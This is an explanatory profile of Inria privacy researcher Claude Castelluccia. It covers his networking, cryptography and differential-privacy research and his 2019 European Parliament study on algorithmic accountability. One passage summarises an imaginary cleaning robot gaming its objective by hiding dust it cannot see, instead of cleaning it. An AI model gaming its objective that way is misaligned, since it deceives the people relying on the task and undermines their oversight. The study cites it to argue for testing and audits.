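# Claude Castelluccia: research on networks and privacy, and public work on algorithms

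## Who is Claude Castelluccia, and how did he come to work on privacy?

Claude Castelluccia is a computer scientist in Grenoble and a research director at Inria, the French national research institute for digital science and technology. He first worked on keeping devices connected as they move between networks, then on the security of those devices, and since about 2010 mainly on privacy. People outside computer science are more likely to know him from public debate about algorithms. He and his Inria colleague Daniel Le Métayer wrote a study of algorithmic decisions for the European Parliament in 2019, and he later sat on the board of the CNIL until August 2026.

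Inria organises its research in project teams, small groups that each work on one subject under one leader. Castelluccia led Privatics, its privacy team. A board of 18 commissioners governs the CNIL, France's independent data protection authority. Much of the authority's work concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law that has set rules since May 2018 for how organisations collect, store and process personal data. Boutet (2024) explains in *AI and privacy* that the GDPR aims to strengthen people's rights and make that processing more transparent.

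### Mobile networks

dblp's *Claude Castelluccia*, his page in a public bibliography of computer science, begins in 1993 with an article on recovering speech packets that a network has lost. Between 1994 and 1997 he published with Walid Dabbous on building communication software, including a method for generating efficient protocol code from an abstract specification. In 1998 he turned to mobility, with three conference papers in one year.

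Two of his co-authors on one of those papers, Xinhua Zhao and Mary Baker, worked at Stanford on MosquitoNet, which they and their colleagues describe in *Supporting Mobility in MosquitoNet* as an attempt to give mobile computers continuous Internet access. His speaker biography in Université Grenoble Alpes' *An Introduction to DataVeillance (Data + Surveillance)* mentions visiting research positions at Stanford and the University of California, Irvine. It gives no dates, but his joint papers with Zhao and Baker, in 1998 and 2001, suggest he was at Stanford in the late 1990s.

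His main result from this period is Hierarchical Mobile IPv6. Routers use a packet's Internet address to decide where to deliver it, so a phone that moves to another network needs a new address, and packets sent to the old one don't reach it. Mobile IPv6, the mobility standard for the version of the Internet protocol with 128-bit addresses, gives the phone a permanent home address and a "home agent", a router on its home network. After each move, the phone sends the home agent a "binding update" with its new temporary address, and the home agent forwards its traffic there. The phone can also send updates to the computers it is exchanging data with, so that their packets reach it directly.

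Suppose a phone's owner is walking through an airport in Japan with three connections open. The phone's home agent is in France, all three correspondents are also in Europe, and a message to Europe and back takes 250 milliseconds. When the phone comes into range of a new router and gets a new address, it has to send an update to the home agent and to each correspondent. The update to the home agent takes half a round trip, or 125 milliseconds, and until it arrives, the home agent keeps forwarding packets to the old address. Updating the correspondents takes longer, because proving to each one that the update is genuine takes about one and a half round trips, or 375 milliseconds, even if no packets are lost. The phone can run these exchanges in parallel, but some data still goes missing, and the phone has to repeat the process at the next router.

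*Hierarchical Mobile IPv6 (HMIPv6) Mobility Management* (Soliman, Castelluccia and colleagues, 2008) remedies this with a router in the visited network, called a Mobility Anchor Point, that acts as a local home agent. When the phone arrives, nearby routers announce the anchor's address to it, and the phone takes two addresses of its own. It gives the home agent and the correspondents a regional address, which belongs to the anchor's part of the network. It also registers a local address with the anchor, which belongs to the router the phone is attached to. Packets from Europe travel to the regional address, where the anchor picks them up, wraps each in a new packet and sends it to the local address.

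Now, on the same walk through the airport, the phone changes its local address and sends one message to tell the anchor, whether it has three correspondents or thirty. If the round trip to the anchor takes 10 milliseconds, traffic switches to the new path after about 5. The correspondents and the home agent don't need new software, because to them the phone appears not to have moved.

The phone avoids notifying its home agent and every correspondent only while it stays in the anchor's area. Once the routers around it announce a different anchor, it takes a new regional address and has to notify them all, as before. An operator must also install the anchor, and much traffic then depends on it, so the specification includes procedures for detecting and handling an anchor's failure. The specification also lets a phone register with several anchors at once, so that packets for a machine on the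 same link don't have to travel to the top of the operator's network and back.

Castelluccia published the idea in two 1998 papers and a 2000 journal article. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, issued a first specification as an experimental document, *Hierarchical Mobile IPv6 Mobility Management (HMIPv6)* (Soliman, Castelluccia and colleagues, 2005). The 2008 version replaced it as a Proposed Standard. That status shows that the design survived years of engineering review, but not how many operators installed an anchor.

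The scheme also offers privacy, a subject of his later work. Outsiders see only the regional address, so the phone can hide its exact location from its correspondents and its own home agent.

### Addresses that prove their owner

An attacker can also misuse a binding update by falsely telling a server that an address has moved, which diverts the traffic meant for that address. Montenegro and Castelluccia (2002) set out to stop this attack in *Statistically Unique and Cryptographically Verifiable (SUCV) Identifiers and Addresses*. Gabriel Montenegro worked at the French laboratory of Sun Microsystems, near Grenoble.

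They argue that checking the sender's identity does not solve the problem, because it does not establish which addresses the sender may redirect. Many networks lend addresses for a limited time, so a laptop that held an address yesterday could identify itself truthfully, correctly report that it had used the address, and then hijack the traffic of whoever holds it today. The server needs proof of ownership, and in 2002 no mechanism for providing it existed on the scale of the Internet. The designers also could not assume that there would be a central authority to certify who owned which address.

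Their answer was to build the proof into the address. The device first generates a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it can show to anybody. It then runs the public key through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of bits and which nobody can practically run backwards. In the paper's notation, with PK for the public key,

sucvHID = hmac-sha-1-64(sha1(imprint), sha1(PK))

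where the imprint is a 64-bit value, for instance a random number, that makes brute-force attacks harder to reuse, and the result is 64 bits long. An IPv6 address has 128 bits. The first 64 tell routers which network to aim for, and the device fills the other 64 with its hash.

When the device wants a server to accept a redirection, the two run a short protocol:

1. The device opens the exchange with a random number.
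2. The server returns that number with a small computational puzzle and its half of a key agreement. The puzzle makes it expensive to flood the server with false requests.
3. The device sends the solution, its public key, the imprint and its own half of the key agreement, and signs the message with its private key.
4. The server checks the solution and the signature, then hashes the public key and the imprint itself. If the result matches the second half of the device's address, the device owns the address.

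Both sides then share a session key that protects later updates, so the device does not need to sign again each time it moves, as long as it keeps the same hash in its address.

An attacker who wants the victim's address must find another key pair that hashes to the same value. The method also blocks a second attack, in which the attacker starts a large download from a server and then claims to have moved to the victim's address, so that the server floods the victim with data. This attack fails if the server demands proof for the new address too.

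The paper acknowledges the method's limits. One of the 64 bits has a fixed value, so a thief would need on the order of 2^63 attempts, about nine billion billion. That was a serious barrier in 2002 but a low one by the standards of cryptography. A longer identifier of about 125 usable bits is available, but it leaves no room for routing information, and a device that uses it can only act as a client. The calculations were also too heavy for the pocket computers and sensors of the time. The paper proposes that the home agent do the heavy calculations for these devices and pass them the session key, which requires each device to trust its home agent and share a secret with it.

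Another gap is that the basic protocol proves the device's address to the server but not the server's address to the device, so an intruder could pose as the server and learn the session keys. To prevent this, the server needs the same kind of address and has to sign its reply. Because anyone can generate a key pair, the proof verifies only an address, not the identity of the person or company using it.

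Montenegro and Castelluccia share credit for the idea, and they acknowledge in the paper that an earlier scheme for forming addresses was very similar to theirs. In *Wow! I came up with the same scheme*, a message to a mailing list, Montenegro wrote that he had been working on his own version, and had discussed it with only a couple of people, including Castelluccia, when he read that somebody else had arrived at the same addresses. Their proposal to the IETF, *SUCV Identifiers and Addresses* (Montenegro and Castelluccia, 2002), expired without becoming a standard. At Inria, Laganier reported a working implementation for the FreeBSD operating system in *sucvP* (2003). The principle entered the standards in March 2005 under the name Cryptographically Generated Addresses, in a specification by Tuomas Aura. The sucvP project page treats that name and SUCV as synonyms.

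### From security to privacy

dblp lists no title by Castelluccia on security before 2002, but all three of its entries for that year are on the subject: the paper with Montenegro, a note on protecting a routing protocol against impersonation, and a note on digital signatures. From 2004 to 2009 he published repeatedly with Gene Tsudik, a cryptographer who, according to UC Irvine's *Gene Tsudik*, has taught there since 2000. Their work included methods for adding up encrypted sensor readings without decrypting them. Other papers from those years dealt with attacks on small embedded devices and, in 2009, with controlling access to medical implants.

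In 2008 he submitted a thesis, *De la mobilité à la sécurité des réseaux* ("From mobility to the security of networks"), to the Grenoble Institute of Technology. The title describes the course of his research up to then. The bibliography does not list the degree, but it was most likely a habilitation, the French qualification for directing research, rather than a first doctorate, because he submitted the thesis fifteen years after his first article.

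Castelluccia's work had touched on privacy for some time. The 2002 paper already deals with a conflict between security and privacy. A device that keeps the same provable identifier on every network is safe from hijackers, but an eavesdropper can recognise it wherever it goes. Montenegro and Castelluccia advised devices that want anonymity to use short-lived identifiers, and two years later, with Francis Dupont, they published a privacy extension for Mobile IPv6. Around 2010 privacy became Castelluccia's main subject. That year he and two co-authors published a study of what web searches disclose about the people who make them, and all five of his 2011 conference papers concern privacy, including work on traceable usernames and electricity meters. He also continued his security research, working on passwords and authentication until 2017.

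The two fields overlap but are not the same, which helps to explain why Inria gave privacy its own team. *Cybersecurity* (Kremer, Mé and colleagues, 2019), an Inria survey to which Castelluccia contributed, describes privacy as "the confidentiality of the link between persons and data". According to the survey, privacy often relies on cryptography but has its own methods, and studying it often means taking law, economics and sociology into account.

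Privatics was created in 2013, and Castelluccia headed it from 1 July 2014 to 31 October 2019, according to the *PRIVATICS* entry in RNSR, the French state's register of research units. He was already a research director by February 2013, since Killijian (2013), in *Contributions à la résilience et au respect de la vie privée*, lists him with that title on a thesis jury. CPDP's conference biography *Nataliia Bielova* equates the rank with a tenured full professorship. Castelluccia had previously worked in the Inria team Planète. Privatics was a new team alongside Planète, since Inria names the two as separate partners in CAPPRIS, a joint project on privacy rights that Privatics coordinated.

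The register lists no successor to Castelluccia, and its record, updated in December 2024, marks the unit as closed. But the team has continued. The programme of a June 2026 privacy workshop, APVP (2026), lists a speaker from Privatics, and Inria (2026) was advertising a doctoral post in the team's Lyon branch that August.

In Grenoble, Castelluccia also helped set up two university institutes, one for data and one for cybersecurity, and joined the city's institute for artificial intelligence, according to a speaker's biography at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. The same biography lists him as teaching in the computer science and law departments of Université Grenoble Alpes, and at Skema business school and Sciences Po in Paris. His doctoral students at Privatics included Raouf Kerkouche, who worked on training shared models without pooling people's raw data. Kerkouche writes in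 *User:Raouf.kerkouche* that he later returned to Inria as a tenured researcher.

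## What did his privacy research find?

Several of Castelluccia's main results let an organisation compute a total, or train a model, without seeing the individual data behind it. For example, an electricity company can balance its network using a neighbourhood's total consumption, without knowing what each home consumes. In other studies, he and his co-authors measured how much a stranger could learn from search suggestions, usernames and online adverts.

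### Adding up encrypted readings

The earliest of these methods was for wireless sensors that run on small batteries. In *Efficient Aggregation of encrypted data in Wireless Sensor Networks*, Castelluccia, Mykletun and Tsudik (2005) considered networks in which readings pass from sensor to sensor towards a base station. A popular sensor of the time used about as much energy to transmit one bit as to compute 800 instructions, so the sensors near the base station run out of battery first if they have to forward all the readings. They last longer if each sensor adds its own reading to those it receives and sends on only the sum.

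Adding up numbers encrypted with an ordinary cipher gives a meaningless result. The sensors could decrypt, add and encrypt again at every step, but then anyone who captured a sensor near the base station could read the combined data of a large part of the network.

The three authors proposed a cipher that works by addition. Each sensor shares a secret with the base station, and both derive from it a new key k for every reading m. The sensor sends

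c = m + k (mod M)

where "mod M" means that counting starts again from zero at M, as a clock does at twelve.

Suppose M is 100 and three sensors read 3, 5 and 2, with keys 40, 17 and 60. The sensors send 43, 22 and 62, which add up to 127, or 27 modulo 100. The base station has the sum of the keys, which is 117, or 17 modulo 100. It subtracts 17 from 27 and gets 10, the sum of the readings. The sensors along the way add the encrypted numbers without decrypting any other sensor's reading.

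A random key hides the reading completely. An eavesdropper who picks up 43 cannot tell whether it is a reading of 3 with key 40 or a reading of 90 with key 53, because both keys are equally likely. This holds only if the keys are truly random and no sensor uses one twice. In practice a generator produces the keys from the shared secret, so the generator has to be secure. The 2005 paper suggests RC4, which the IETF banned from encrypted web connections in 2015, but a stronger generator can replace it. M must also be larger than the highest possible total, or the sum wraps round and comes out wrong.

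The authors calculate that the method cuts traffic in a network of 364 nodes to about a quarter of what it would be if the sensors forwarded every reading. It also spreads the load more evenly. In a larger network with seven levels of sensors, those nearest the base station would each send 68,859 bits per round without addition and 75 bits with it, provided every sensor responds. The network must also report which sensors did not respond, so that the base station can subtract the right keys. If 30% do not respond, the 75 bits grow to 2,700.

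The scheme can compute averages, and also variances if the sensors send the squares of their readings, but not a maximum or a minimum. The cipher does not prevent tampering, since anyone who adds 5 to an encrypted sum adds 5 to the result. In 2009 Castelluccia, Tsudik and colleagues published a journal version, *Efficient and provably secure aggregation of encrypted data in wireless sensor networks*, with Aldar Chan as a new co-author. It adds a check that protects the total against tampering by outsiders.

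### Smart meters and differential privacy

In a sensor network, the base station holds all the keys, and its owner usually owns the sensors too. With electricity meters, households may distrust the supplier that collects the readings. A meter that reports every few minutes can reveal which appliances are running, and so whether anyone is at home. In *DREAM*, a technical report on a system they first presented in 2011, Acs and Castelluccia (2012) changed the cipher so that the supplier can decrypt only the total for a group of homes.

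Each meter still encrypts its reading with a key that it shares with the supplier. It also shares a secret number with each of several other meters in its group. In each pair, one meter adds the number to its message and the other subtracts it. The supplier does not know these numbers, so it cannot read any individual message, but the numbers cancel out when it adds up the messages from the whole group.

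Even an exact total can give a household away. A supplier that already knew the consumption of 99 homes out of 100 could find the last one by subtraction. DREAM therefore adds random noise to meet a standard called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change what comes out. A computation A meets it if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person, and any set S of possible results,

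P(A(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D₂) ∈ S)

The number ε is often called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose an observer knows everything about a dataset except one yes-or-no fact about Alice, and thinks yes and no are equally likely. After seeing the result, the observer can guess right at most 73% of the time if ε is 1, and at most 52% if ε is 0.1.

The usual way to meet the standard is to add noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. The noise must be proportional to the largest amount one household could contribute, divided by ε. Choosing who adds the noise is difficult because a supplier could leave it out, and if every meter added the full amount, the total would be too noisy to be useful.

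Acs and Castelluccia solved this with a known property of the Laplace distribution. Laplace noise can be split into any number of independent pieces, each the difference between two random draws from a gamma distribution. Each meter adds one piece to its reading, and the pieces add up to exactly the noise required. A single piece is too small to hide a household's reading, so each meter must also encrypt what it sends.

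They had no detailed real data, so they tested the system on 3,000 simulated households on a working day in November. With readings every ten minutes, an ε of 1 for each reading and random groups of 100 homes, the supplier's total was off by 13% on average. Grouping homes with similar consumption cut the error to 7%, because the noise has to be large enough to hide the largest consumer in the group. They also assumed that the highest consumption was known in advance, but a real system would have to estimate it.

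The main weakness is that privacy budgets add up. A day contains 144 ten-minute readings, so in the worst case a household's ε for the day is 144, which guarantees almost no privacy. Most homes have a lower ε because they consume less than the largest consumer in their group. But Acs and Castelluccia still found high values and concluded that it may be difficult to hide whether people are at home.

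They had more success in hiding what people were doing. In their test, even the best-informed attacker was off by at least 1.7 hours when estimating when someone had switched on an appliance such as a kettle or an iron. Larger groups also help, because going from 100 to 200 homes allows twice the noise for about the same percentage error.

DREAM was an early design in a field that has since grown. A 2018 survey, *Differential Privacy Techniques for Cyber Physical Systems*, lists it with newer systems, including one from the same year that also combines noise with encrypted totals.

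### What searches, usernames and adverts give away

While designing these protections, Castelluccia measured what existing services leaked. In 2010 Google kept signed-in users' search history unless they turned it off, and used it to suggest searches as they typed. Google often asked for the password again before showing the full history, but not before showing the suggestions, which travelled over unencrypted connections along with a cookie that identified the user.

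*Private Information Disclosure from Web Searches* (Castelluccia, De Cristofaro and Perito, 2010) showed that someone on the same open wireless network as a user could copy the user's cookie and use search suggestions to rebuild much of their search history, including searches made months earlier on a secure connection at home.

They tried it on volunteers' accounts, ten according to the paper's text and twelve according to its results table. On average, they recovered 65% of the searches where the person had clicked on a result, or 34% of the full history. In a simulation with 20 million searches that AOL had released in 2006, the rate for clicked searches was 64%.

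To estimate how many people were at risk, they recorded a week of traffic at a research centre and at an exit point of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. About 15% of Google users at the research centre and 23% of those on Tor were signed in with their search history turned on.

The copied cookies also gave access to other services. Of 872 accounts seen on Tor, the researchers' software could reach the address book for 87% and the owner's name for 75%. The software kept only totals, but the accounts belonged to ordinary Tor users who had not volunteered, and the researchers had themselves written that experimenting on uninformed users would raise legal and ethical issues.

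Castelluccia and colleagues sent Google their report on 23 February 2010. Google temporarily stopped drawing suggestions from users' histories and moved the history page to encrypted connections. In October 2011 it began encrypting signed-in users' searches by default, so the attack no longer works as they described it.

Usernames are harder to protect because they are meant to be seen. In *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* (2011), Perito, Castelluccia and colleagues asked how likely two accounts on different websites are to belong to the same person, given only their usernames. They collected about 3.5 million usernames from public Google profiles and 6.5 million from eBay.

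From these they built a statistical model of which characters tend to follow which, so that they could estimate the probability P(u) that someone would choose the username u, even one that the model had never seen. They then expressed how distinctive the name is in bits:

I(u) = −log₂ P(u)

Each extra bit halves the number of people likely to have picked the name. It takes about 30 bits to single out one person among a billion, and the average username on both sites had more than 35. Among a billion people, the expected number who would pick a given 35-bit username by coincidence is only about 0.03. In every collection they tested, at least three quarters of usernames had 30 bits or more.

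People also use different names on different sites, but the names tend to resemble each other. Some Google users had listed their other accounts on their profiles, which gave the researchers 10,000 pairs of different usernames, each pair belonging to one person. Turning one name in a pair into the other took about four single-character changes on average, compared with twelve for random pairs.

Their method compares the possibility that two people chose the names independently with the possibility that one person altered the first name to make the second. A small change to a rare name is strong evidence that one person chose both, but an equally small change to a common name, such as "sarah" to "sarah2", is weak evidence. When they mixed the 10,000 true pairs with 10,000 false ones, the method found 71% of the true pairs with few mistakes.

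Perito and colleagues could not test the method on dating or medical sites, and they note that people who list their accounts publicly may care less about privacy than others do. The method also fails against anyone who deliberately picks unrelated names. The test was much smaller than a real search, which would compare a username with many millions of others. A real search would find far more lookalikes, and more of its matches would be wrong.

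When somebody opens a web page, an advertising exchange can auction the ad space on it before the page has finished loading. Olejnik, who worked with Castelluccia at Inria, compares this to high-frequency trading, with sales completed in tens of milliseconds. Bidders receive information about the visitor and the page to help them decide what the space is worth. Two companies can also use cookie matching to work out that their separate identifiers refer to the same browser, so they don't have to guess whether two records belong to the same person.

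In *Selling Off Privacy at Auction* (2014), Olejnik, Tran and Castelluccia studied a collection of people's browsing histories to see how much of them leaked in this way. They detected 41 companies that served adverts through such auctions and more than 125 that used cookie matching. A large part of people's browsing histories reached outside companies through the auctions, and elements of those histories routinely sold for less than $0.0005.

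Olejnik and Castelluccia then built a tool, described in *To bid or not to bid?*, that shows users when an advert comes from an auction and how much the advertiser paid. It recorded 17,289 winning bids from about 70 bidders, averaging $0.0012 each and totalling about $21. Each winning bid paid for the advertising space as well as the information about the visitor, but the sums show how little it cost to learn that a particular person had opened a particular page.

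*The Leaking Battery* (2015), by Olejnik, Gunes Acar, Castelluccia and Claudia Diaz, showed that a laptop's battery can help websites track its owner. A browser feature lets websites check how much charge a device has left, so that they can use less power when it runs low. Firefox on Linux reported the level so precisely that a site could calculate the battery's capacity. The level and capacity together could identify a device for a short time, even if its owner had deleted all cookies.

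Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rounded the numbers as the researchers had proposed. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, later advised all browser makers against exposing such precise readings. In 2017 Mozilla removed websites' access to the feature.

### Training models on hospital records

Castelluccia's later work applied encrypted totals and noise to machine learning. Hospitals would get a better model for predicting which patients are in danger if they trained it on all their records, but they may be unable to share them. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to the participants, who each train it on their own records and send back only the changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The server averages the changes and starts another round.

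In federated learning, the records stay where they are, but other researchers had shown that an attacker who sees the model updates can sometimes tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or even reconstruct parts of it. *Compression Boosts Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and colleagues, 2020) therefore combined federated learning with differential privacy.

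In each round, a participant scales its update down if it exceeds a set size S, adds its share of the noise, and masks the result with numbers that cancel out in the sum, as in DREAM. The server learns only the noisy total. The guarantee covers everything one participant contributes, rather than a single patient's record, and allows a 1 in 100,000 probability of failure.

Noise is especially harmful here because it has to go into every number the participants send, and the model for hospitals had about 1.5 million weights. Most of these hardly change in any one round, so the noise is much larger than the changes. Kerkouche and his co-authors found that sending fewer numbers reduces the damage. They applied a mathematical transform similar to the one that compresses photographs and kept only the first 5% of the resulting values. The participants add their noise to those values, and the server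 estimates the full update from the noisy sum. This works with the masks because adding compressed updates gives the same result as compressing their sum.

Kerkouche, Ács and colleagues (2021) used a simpler method in *Constrained Differentially Private Federated Learning for Low-bandwidth Devices*. Before training starts, the server picks the weights that matter most, as few as 0.1% of the total. Participants train only those and leave the rest fixed. This reduces traffic both to and from the server, whereas the 2020 method compresses only what participants send.

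They tested both methods on records of about 1.27 million admissions to 415 American hospitals, predicting which patients would die in hospital. The predictions used patients' age, sex and type of admission, the drugs they received on the first day, and the complexity of their medication. Only about 3% died, so a model that always predicted survival would be right 97% of the time and still be useless. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions among patients who died and the share among those who survived, so that a coin toss scores 0.5.

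| Balanced accuracy on the hospital data | Kerkouche and colleagues, 2020 | Kerkouche and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection, no compression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Differential privacy, no compression | 0.70 (ε = 0.99) | 0.66 (ε = 0.91) |
| Differential privacy with compression | 0.69 (ε = 1) | 0.69 (ε = 0.97) |
| Reduction in data sent to the server | 95% | 99.9% |

Privacy thus lowered accuracy by about five points. With the 2021 method, a participant sent about 10 kilobytes on average over the whole training, compared with almost 12 megabytes for ordinary federated learning.

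It is less clear whether compression made the hospital model more accurate. The 2021 figures suggest a gain of three points over uncompressed private training, but uncompressed private training had scored 0.70 a year earlier, slightly above both compressed methods. The gain was much clearer on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of clothes, where compression raised private training's accuracy from 0.61 to 0.78 in the first paper and from 0.56 to 0.81 in the second.

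The choice of weights was crucial at the highest compression. When the participants trained a random 0.1% of the weights instead, the hospital model did no better than chance. To choose well, the server needs public data that resembles the private data. The researchers found none for the hospitals, so they used the records of 356 patients from the database itself. The privacy guarantee does not cover those patients.

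The experiment was also easier than a real collaboration between hospitals would be. Its settings list 5,011 participants, about twelve for each hospital in the database, so the simulated participants were not the hospitals themselves. With only 415 participants, each would have fewer others to hide among, and the same privacy guarantee would probably reduce accuracy more. The method also assumes that participants follow the rules, though they may try to learn about each other's data, so it does not protect against one that sends false updates to spoil the model.

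Loss of accuracy has remained the main obstacle to training with differential privacy. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights trained this way from scratch, with an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Google trained it on data in its own computing centres, not by federated learning, but the noise similarly reduced its performance. By Google's own comparison, the model performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

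## What has he argued about algorithms, facial recognition and manipulation?

Castelluccia wrote most of his work on these subjects with Daniel Le Métayer, a fellow privacy specialist in Inria's Privatics team. Their main joint work is the study for the European Parliament, published by its Panel for the Future of Science and Technology in March 2019. In it, they argue that organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people should have to show that the algorithms work properly. Otherwise the people affected have to find the faults themselves.

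### Why code and explanations are not enough

*Understanding algorithmic decision-making* (Castelluccia and Le Métayer, 2019) covers algorithmic decision systems, which are software that makes decisions about people or supports those who make them. Its examples include credit scores and COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit further crimes.

They distinguish transparency, explainability and accountability, which other writers often confuse. A system is transparent if its code, design documents, parameters and training data are available, at least to auditors. It is explainable if people can also get explanations of how it works or why it produced a result. The organisation behind the system is accountable if it must justify its actions and risks a sanction if the justification is inadequate.

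Transparency does little for someone a bank has refused a loan, because most people cannot read source code, and even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Access to the code mainly helps auditors and regulators, who can examine it under a confidentiality agreement so that the company does not have to show it to competitors.

Explanations are more useful to the applicant, but getting one and challenging the decision can take time, persistence and some technical knowledge. An applicant also can't see a pattern from a single explanation. A bank could truthfully tell a woman that it refused her because she had recently changed jobs, and she would not know that it had approved men who had done the same. Somebody would have to examine the decisions on all the applicants to find that out.

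Castelluccia and Le Métayer consider accountability the most important requirement for protecting individuals. They accept that it works only if certification is rigorous, audits are regular and sanctions are large enough to matter. Regulators also need money, expertise and the power to inspect a system's code and, if necessary, its training data.

### Machine-learning accidents

The study also covers accidents, in which a system does unintended harm because its designers gave it the wrong objective or made mistakes in training it. Castelluccia and Le Métayer take five kinds of accident from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who illustrate them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

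- The robot knocks over a vase because nothing in its objective tells it to avoid damage.
- It covers the dust with something it cannot see through, which meets its objective without any cleaning.
- It gets too little feedback to learn that it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones.
- It experiments to learn about its surroundings, and puts a mop in an electrical socket.
- It learned to clean factories, and works badly in an office.

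Each has partial remedies. Designers can, for example, penalise a robot for side effects or let it experiment in a simulation. But a penalty only prevents the accidents that designers have thought of. The study calls for a unified approach to preventing such harm and, at a minimum, extensive testing before any large-scale use, with independent audits and human oversight.

In the same pages, Castelluccia and Le Métayer briefly mention the risk of machines surpassing human intelligence. They call it an extreme scenario and say it is "probably more useful at this stage" to discuss less speculative risks. Their example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from the bright sky behind it. They were making a judgement about priorities, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, and did not argue that a catastrophe was impossible or estimate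 how likely one was.

### What they proposed

The study groups its proposals under five headings:

1. On research, it asks for more work across disciplines and for confidential access to data that companies hold. Researchers should also be free to reverse-engineer a system, working out how it operates in order to explain it or look for bias, even if the owner claims a trade secret.
2. A public debate should involve everyone concerned and include the question of whether to use an algorithm at all.
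3. Legislators should act only once they understand the problem, the debate has taken place and existing law has proved insufficient. The study warns that hasty legislation could create more problems than it solves.
4. Developers need practical tools for building fair, secure and explainable systems, because most are not experts in these subjects. Certifiers need tools for testing the results.
5. Operators should carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before deployment, unless the system clearly has no significant effect on people's lives. Certification should be compulsory in some areas, such as justice and healthcare.

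Castelluccia and Le Métayer want separate bodies to certify and oversee systems in each sector, because a medical device and a credit score raise different problems. Ethics committees can work across sectors, but their job is to organise debate and make recommendations, not to enforce rules.

The GDPR already requires an assessment for risky uses of personal data. Castelluccia and his co-author see the lack of publication and outside review as a major weakness of these assessments, and they want algorithmic assessments to include both. They also want an assessment to cover the risks of not using a system, since human decision-makers have biases too.

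### How an assessment would work

The study leaves the full method to others but sets out three questions. Suppose a bank wants software to decide who gets a loan.

The first is whether the system is legitimate in its purpose (including whose interests it serves), its technique and its criteria. Machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, so the software may reject people for something that has no bearing on whether they will repay. The criteria may be objectionable even if they predict well. Castelluccia and Le Métayer mention a Facebook patent that could let a bank refuse someone whose friends have a low average credit rating.

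If the system passes, the assessors next examine its accuracy, fairness, privacy, security and reliability, and the bank must justify its choices where these conflict. Fairness is especially difficult because it has several definitions that can be incompatible. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 applicants each, of whom 200 in the first and 400 in the second would fail to repay. In each neighbourhood, the software rejects three quarters of those who would fail to repay, and 60% of the applicants it rejects would have failed to repay. By these measures it treats the neighbourhoods equally, but it wrongly rejects 100 of the 800 reliable applicants in the first (12.5%) and 200 of the 600 in the second (33%).

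No programmer can remove this conflict as long as the neighbourhoods' repayment rates differ and the predictions are imperfect. The study treats the choice between definitions as a political and ethical decision that assessors can only make explicit.

The last question is how the system fits in with the people around it. The bank should disclose and explain as much as possible, and justify anything it withholds. One possible justification is that applicants could use the information to cheat. For example, an applicant who knows that the software counts lease contracts can merge several into one. That may be a reason to tell the public less, but not to refuse an independent review. Applicants also need a way to challenge decisions, and regulators need to repeat their audits if the software keeps changing.

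### When people take a machine's advice

A bank may also leave the final decision to an employee who sees the software's advice. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) ran experiments with 901 participants to test how people use such advice.

First, 305 people each answered 50 questions of one kind. They judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a person in a photograph was over 21, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their partner again. The researchers used the answers to create three equally accurate types of artificial adviser. One type made mistakes only on the questions that people found hardest, another only on those they found easiest, and the third at random.

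The other 596 people answered each question, saw an adviser's answer and then gave a final one. After each of the first 25 questions, they learned who had been right. They did not learn this for the other 25, but they gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one.

When people disagreed with an adviser, they took its advice 43% of the time if it made human-like mistakes and 26% of the time if it failed on easy questions. They also rated the human-like adviser as more accurate, although it was not. But the adviser that failed on easy questions changed more answers overall, because it disagreed with people on 57% of questions, compared with 26% for the human-like one. It also improved people's accuracy slightly more, though the difference was barely significant.

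These results suggest that human oversight is a weak safeguard when the software and the employee tend to make the same mistakes. The employee already agrees with the wrong answer, so has little reason to check it. Software with different weaknesses could correct more of the employee's errors, but its odd mistakes make people less willing to follow its advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no sign that either type of software helped people tell good advice from bad.

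The advisers were deliberately extreme. The participants were Americans recruited online, who were on average younger and more educated than the general population. Judges and loan officers, who have more experience and more at stake, may behave differently.

### The companion study and the AI Act

The following month, the Parliament's panel published a second study, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019), by Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham and colleagues. They agree that releasing source code often achieves little, and they see transparency mainly as a means to accountability. But they say more about why accountability is difficult. Several companies may control different parts of one system, nobody can test it under all possible conditions, and many small decisions can add up to a large effect.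 These problems also limit what the audits and certificates that Castelluccia and Le Métayer propose could establish.

Koene and colleagues also consider making companies legally liable to compensate people for harm, even if nobody proved the company had been careless. The level of liability could depend on how transparent and critical the system was. This would give companies a reason to be careful even where inspectors missed a fault. The companion study gives more weight to whistleblowers and international coordination.

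The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, includes much of what Castelluccia and Le Métayer asked for. It classes most software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A bank must assess how such software would affect fundamental rights before using it. Authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code if documents and tests are not enough to show whether it complies. Breaches of the duties for such systems can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

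The Act departs from the 2019 proposals in other ways. The maker of credit-scoring software checks its own compliance, without an outside certifier. The bank must assess the risks to people, but it does not have to compare them with the risks of having staff decide. The Act also settles much of the question of legitimacy in advance by listing banned practices, whereas the study would have assessors consider whether each system is legitimate.

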